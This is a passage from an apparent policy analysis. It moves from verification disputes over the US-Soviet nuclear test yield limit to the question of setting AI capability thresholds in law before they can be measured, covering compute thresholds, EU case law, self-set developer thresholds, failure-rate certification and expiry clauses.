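The Nevada test embarrassed the Americans, because CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation of the limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations, the kind of instrument the US government had dismissed as unreliable, measured 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS reported was the planned yield. American officials insisted that the test was below the limit, and they were probably right, since a true yield of 140 is well within CORRTEX's margin of error. But they had not made the same allowance for high readings from Soviet tests.

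*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated the yield at 118 kilotons, using four stations within about 750 kilometres. The estimate used a Nevada formula, but applied it to Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and largely avoid the hot rock below. The P-wave curves above show the yields analysts would have estimated for such a test with different corrections.

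| Correction to the Nevada P-wave curve | A 118-kiloton test reads as | A 150-kiloton test reads as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 416 |
| Half (0.175) | 197 | 250 |
| Full (0.35) | 118 | 150 |

With no correction, or only half the correction, the explosion would have looked like a violation, even though American scientists were at the site and both governments had agreed that it would be legal. The governments had still not published the official yields when the 1990s review appeared, so outside scientists could check their estimates only against the agreed range. The review nevertheless concludes that the experiment confirmed the correction of about 0.35.

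Other data supported the same conclusion. The planned exchange took place in June 1988, 12 years after the limit began to apply. The US government refused to publish the Soviet yields, although the Soviets had reportedly agreed, and a lawsuit to release them failed. In 1989 Soviet scientists published yields for many of their tests in a journal. Ringdal (1989) compared four of these yields with records from a Norwegian seismic array and found that Lg waves tracked the yields much more closely than P waves did. The Semipalatinsk curve also doesn't depend on Soviet honesty, since leaving out the published Soviet yields hardly changes it.

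### Inspection rights that came too late

The two countries agreed on a new protocol in June 1990. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the explosion on site and record it at three seismic stations in the testing country. A few on-site measurements would be enough to calibrate the stations for later tests.

The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on 24 October, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force. The United States therefore never used the right to measure Soviet explosions properly, which the treaty gave it after 16 years of argument about measuring them.

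### Did either side keep to it?

Both sides probably kept to the limit, apart from perhaps a few small excesses. The Office of Technology Assessment lists P-wave estimates for the six largest tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986, which range from 140 to 176 kilotons and average 153. A few estimates above the limit are normal, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure slightly high. With a lower correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests came out above 150 kilotons, as did roughly the same number of American tests when analysts used the same method.

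The six estimates assume a correction of 0.35, so they cannot prove that it was right. The distribution of Soviet yields is better evidence, because a wrong correction multiplies every yield by about the same factor and would only shift a ceiling that already existed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had little reason to be lenient, studied the distribution and concluded that the Soviets were observing a limit, most likely one consistent with 150 kilotons. The 1988 experiment helped show that the ceiling was near 150 kilotons rather than 250.

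*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, makes the opposing case, arguing that the Soviets nearly doubled the size of their tests within a year after the United States lowered its estimates. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan did grow at about that time. But the Office of Technology Assessment points to a similar pattern there before the treaty, and the Soviets may also have moved their bigger tests there from an Arctic site. With the full correction, even the larger tests come out near 150 kilotons. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely", reporting only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

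None of this rules out an occasional test at 165 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted that risk because they thought one slightly oversized test would bring little military benefit and that they would detect a series of them. Even an instrument accurate only to a factor of two could easily distinguish 150 kilotons from a megaton (1,000 kilotons).

The limit's effect is harder to judge. Both countries had conducted many tests above 150 kilotons in the previous decade, according to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987), Sykes argued that compliance had restrained Soviet warhead development. Van der Vink and Paine consider the effect marginal, because more accurate missiles needed less explosive power and designers became better at predicting large yields from small tests.

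The long gap between signature and start date also weakened the limit. For almost two years, the United States could still test new warheads at yields two to seven times the limit. Livermore's director later told the Senate that these tests had supplied enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles, and that the United States normally assumed the Soviets had done the same.

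## Whether to legislate before capability can be measured

American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a limit for nuclear tests before either side could measure the other's explosions well. Waiting for better measurements might not have helped, because the treaty itself provided for the data exchange that would improve them. Legislators writing AI law can likewise attach duties to a capability threshold now and choose the measuring instrument later, or they can wait until testers agree on how to measure capability.

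### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is difficult to time the control of a new technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to decide what to change. Once the harms are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen the problems that air pollution and leaded petrol would cause.

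The dilemma is a tendency that governments often escape. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds many successes in about 40 years of regulation. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, because they can, for example, measure the pollution from a new engine without understanding the engine. They also did fairly well with aviation and nuclear power, where a few expert organisations can build in several layers of protection. They have had more trouble with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

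AI fits all of these descriptions to some extent. A model that helps someone make a known poison creates a danger that chemists already understand, and only a few companies train the most capable models. But the EU AI Act's threshold refers to general capability, which is very diffuse and weakly defined.

### The case for acting early

People may get hurt while scientists are still arguing about whether a product is dangerous. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the EU's precautionary principle to electronic cigarettes, which Pillbox, a seller, argued were largely harmless. The Court held that legislators may restrict a product without waiting for proof if the risk is uncertain but the product could do real harm.

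However, precaution can justify a rule without showing that the rule will protect anyone. The EU's compute threshold, for instance, covers Llama 3.1 405B but misses the more capable DeepSeek-V3. One reply is that a legislature can begin with duties that do little damage if the threshold is wrong. Pillbox objected to notifying the authorities six months before launching a product and suggested common EU standards instead. The Court answered that legislators did not have enough data to write such standards but could require notification in the meantime. This is a good argument for early reporting duties, but a much weaker one for duties that cost a company millions.

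An early law might also produce the missing measurements. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that, at least for now, the main task of regulating the most advanced AI is to help the public and policymakers understand its risks. The nickel law offers some support for legislating early. CEN turned a research method into a standard test because the Directive needed one.

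But a law can also create demand for the wrong measurement. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) warn that companies and officials will put their effort into applying the compute threshold instead of finding out what a model can do. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters.) A duty triggered by capability itself could be worse because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, it would reward developers for not testing their models. A company that comes under the law only when it discovers that its model can help design a virus is better off not running the test. A legislature can avoid this by making the test mandatory, but then it needs another way to decide who must run it.

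Companies also benefit from knowing the rules in advance. Meyers and colleagues dislike the compute threshold but credit it with getting the AI Act's rules started without a long argument over more complex criteria. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission to the Commission, preferred capability tests in principle but accepted a compute threshold in the near term because it could provide legal certainty.

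Advance notice is less useful if the legislature then changes its mind. Companies that had prepared for the high-risk duties due to start in August 2026 learned just before that date that they had another 16 months. Some of their work is probably still useful, because a company can use its data documentation and test results under almost any later rule.

The last argument for legislating early is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how interest groups form around a technology and resist control, so a legislature that waits until 2030 for good benchmarks may no longer have the votes to act. The best objection, from the same article, is that regulation often catches up. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up, and campaigners who lost at first tended to win later, as the harm grew and the remedies got cheaper. But catching up works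 only if the damage in the meantime is gradual and reversible, as it was with smog. Nobody can retrieve every copy of a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

### The case for waiting

People cannot obey a law if they cannot work out whether it applies to them. In EU law this is the principle of legal certainty. In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that a law's reference to a technical standard must be "clear and precise and predictable in its effect", so that people can know their legal position.

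*Pillbox 38* is the leading judgment on laws that set a requirement without a method for measuring it. EU law required electronic cigarettes to deliver nicotine "at consistent levels under normal conditions of use" but prescribed no way to check this. Pillbox objected that the dose depends on how each person inhales. The Court upheld the rule because the required result was clear enough. Two puffs of the same strength, under the same conditions, must release the same amount of nicotine. The Court reasoned that, without an EU method, national governments or manufacturers could choose a reliable one. On another provision, it held that legislators may adopt a general framework and make it more precise later.

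The judgment would make it hard to get the AI Act's capability test annulled, although the two rules differ. A manufacturer can find out whether its electronic cigarette is consistent by testing that product alone, whereas whether an AI model matches "the most advanced" depends on other companies' models and on which tasks count. A court could decide that this leaves the required result too unclear. It would more likely uphold the test, because the compute presumption gives companies some guidance, the Commission can add benchmarks, and EU courts allow legislators broad discretion on complex subjects.

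A rule that satisfies the Court can still be hard to follow, because manufacturers who choose their own method risk having an inspector prefer a different one.

Another reason to wait is that a poor metric can be very hard to remove once it is law. The EU's 2014 tobacco directive limits tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide as measured by a test from ISO standards that the tobacco industry helped to write. Many cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. Smokers cover some of the holes with their fingers and lips, but the test leaves them open (DutchNews.nl, 2022), so the testing machine draws in weaker smoke than many people do.

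In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the authorities to enforce the emission limits for cigarettes as people actually smoke them, using a test called Canadian Intense instead of the ISO method. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the ISO method bound manufacturers but not the general public, because the EU had never published it in the Official Journal. A Rotterdam court then found the method inconsistent with the directive because it took too little account of the filter holes that smokers cover. But in April 2026, according to *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), from the Court of Justice, the Court held that the foundation could not rely on any other method, because the foundation had been able to read the ISO standards.

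This result is reasonable because, if every campaigner and manufacturer could choose a test, the same cigarette could be both legal and illegal. The Commission can also adapt the official method as science advances. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026), a campaign group's account of the ruling, replies that this can take a long time. The same rule creates both legal certainty and metric lock-in, since everyone knows which test counts but no one can use a better one.

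The case is weaker evidence for waiting than it first appears. Cigarettes were already an old technology in 2014, so legislators can lock in a bad metric even after a long wait.

Training compute could become entrenched in a similar way. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute suited regulators partly because they can track the scarce chips and energy that large pretraining runs need. Officials may want to keep the metric even if progress starts to come from sources other than pretraining. So far, though, the industry has shown more interest in changing the threshold than in replacing the metric. The 2025 submission asked the Commission to keep compute for now but raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

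If the law does not specify which companies it covers, officials will have to decide. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* examines how US courts limit an agency's power to fill in a vague definition. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and they expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. An agency that chose its own capability benchmarks could therefore spend years defending them in court.

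Officials can have wide discretion even without a statute. The advocacy group ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Even a vague statute would give a company in that position a text to argue about, but it could also make a temporary practice permanent.

Uncertainty is also harder on small companies. A large developer can pay lawyers to study the guidelines and engineers to run dozens of benchmarks, while a company with 12 employees might drop the product. The industry submission raised the concern that a small company could push a model just below 10²⁵ FLOP over the threshold with a minor change. The Commission's final guidelines mostly solved that problem by counting only modifications that use more than a third of the original compute.

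*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, replies more generally that small developers cannot afford to train models above a high compute threshold. That protects them from a compute threshold but not from a capability threshold. For example, the small company behind the protein model ESM3 could not rule out designation under the AI Act by pointing to its budget.

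Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, doubts that better measurement would be enough. Koonin considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but argues that rules on developing the most advanced systems worldwide face a verification problem unlike that of earlier technologies with military uses. A government cannot apply even a perfect benchmark to a model it does not know about. This is a serious objection to an international limit, but it matters less for a law on products sold at home, since the EU's AI Office can already demand access to a model in order to test it.

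On balance, the arguments support adopting duties early if they are cheap and easy to revise, and being cautious about expensive duties that depend on a capability nobody can measure. Several proposals are designed to avoid that dependence.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend heavily on advanced AI. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing it in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found in its models, including unreleased ones, and how it tested for them. American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies too, because their products change quickly.

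With this trigger, nobody has to measure a model to find out whether the law applies. Regulators also avoid some awkward questions about compute, such as whether to count a failed training run or the operations used to generate training data. They don't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the duties cover everything the company is developing.

A spending threshold shifts some of the difficulty from measuring capability to allocating costs. Suppose a company spends $1.6 billion a year on a data centre that it uses both to develop models and to serve customers. The law does not apply if the company attributes 60% of that cost to development ($960 million), but it does if the company attributes 65% ($1.04 billion). The clause also counts only work on models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so companies could still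 argue about what a model is capable of, or at least about what they intended it to be capable of.

A company might try to evade a spending test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit that they do not have a very good answer for dangerous models from smaller developers. A spending test would probably miss ESM3, for example.

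### Thresholds that developers set themselves

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish them in a safety plan and follow it. Similarly, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define tiers of systemic risk and criteria for accepting a risk, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026). If a model fails a company's own criteria, the company must keep it off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, then reduce the risk and assess the model again.

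If each developer can choose tests that suit its own models and replace them when they become saturated, the legislature doesn't need one test that works for every model. But the developer then also sets the pass mark, and it has the most to gain from a lenient one.

Suppose two developers test how often their models help untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. One has promised extra safeguards if the success rate reaches 50%, and the other if it reaches 80%. If both models score 65%, only the first developer has to add safeguards, and the second can keep its promise without doing anything. California can punish a developer for breaking its plan but not for having a weak one. The AI Office has more power because it can find a developer's risk assessment inadequate, but to do so it needs its own standard of what is adequate.

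Companies can also move their thresholds. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a plan quietly, because a developer that makes a major change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The published plans could also help legislators write a common threshold later by showing which tests developers consider practical.

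### Certifying an accepted failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, borrow an idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They want a public authority to set the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, for each kind of AI system, and the range of input changes, ε, that the system must handle. A tester makes random changes within that range to many sample inputs and uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than δ.

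For the hiring software discussed earlier, the authority might decide that spelling mistakes and changes in layout may reverse no more than 2% of correct decisions. The tester can work out in advance how many applications to sample. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that the method uses, the chance that an average of n independent results is too low by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). For 99% confidence, that gives:

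n = ln(100) ÷ (2t²)

If t is half a percentage point (0.005), n is about 92,000. A measured failure rate of 1.5% would then be low enough to pass. If t is one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which no tester could manage.

Yet Levy and Perl's own example, an automatic braking system, uses aviation's one-in-a-billion rate. Part of their method assumes that certain scores inside the calculation follow a bell curve, which lets a tester estimate rare failures from fewer samples. This assumption often failed for language models given text with random typing errors, though in one comparison the estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is tolerable when the limit is 2%, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

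Certification would settle how to test robustness and how much testing is enough. The authority would still have to decide what failure rate people should accept, and Levy and Perl want it to make that decision openly and in advance. The certificate would not tell the hiring company whether 93% accuracy was good enough, because the tester starts with inputs that the system already gets right. The method does not cover deliberate attacks or fairness. It also could not show whether a general-purpose model is among the most advanced, because it measures only failures.

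### Laws that expire or come up for review

Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to make decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and fixed easily. Legislators can add a review clause, which requires someone to look at the law again. SB 53, for example, requires yearly advice on its definitions. An expiry clause is stronger, because the provision lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

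Both clauses limit how long a bad measure can last, but neither helps anyone measure capability. They leave that problem to a later date, when the reviewers may or may not have better evidence. Croy objects that preparing for correction costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of what will go wrong. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. The objection has less force for compute thresholds, because legislators already know that a threshold fails when models below it outperform models above it.

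An expiry date can also end a useful rule by accident. Britain's provision for alcohol locks in the cars of convicted drink-drivers expired before the courts could use it. Companies may be reluctant to spend money complying with a law that could expire in two years. A legislature could reduce both problems by letting only the threshold expire. The duties would remain, and a spending test would determine which companies they apply to until the legislature agreed on a new threshold.

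### An optional capability test

The 2025 industry submission proposed that the Commission keep the compute thresholds and let companies use a capability test as an alternative. It argued that benchmarks saturate and change too quickly to provide legal certainty on their own. The AI Act already lets a provider above the compute threshold argue that its model is an exception, but the submission called for a more regular procedure, particularly for companies that modify existing models.

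If the test were optional, compute would remain the default, so the Commission would not need benchmarks that work for every model. But someone would still have to choose the tests and the pass mark. Companies would take the test only when it helped them, so it could exempt a weak model that used a lot of compute but would never extend the rules to a strong model that used little.

Much would depend on the scoring rule. A draft of the EU's code of practice would have treated a modified model as no more capable than the original only if it scored no higher on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The submission suggested six categories and would have required this only in a majority of them. A modified model could then become far better at software engineering and at acting autonomously, and still pass by staying level in the other four.

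The stricter rule has the opposite fault, because it can fail a modified model whose capability hasn't changed. Suppose a tester runs 20 benchmarks on a model that is exactly as capable as the original, and it has a 5% probability of exceeding the margin on each one by chance. If the errors are independent, the probability that it fails at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.
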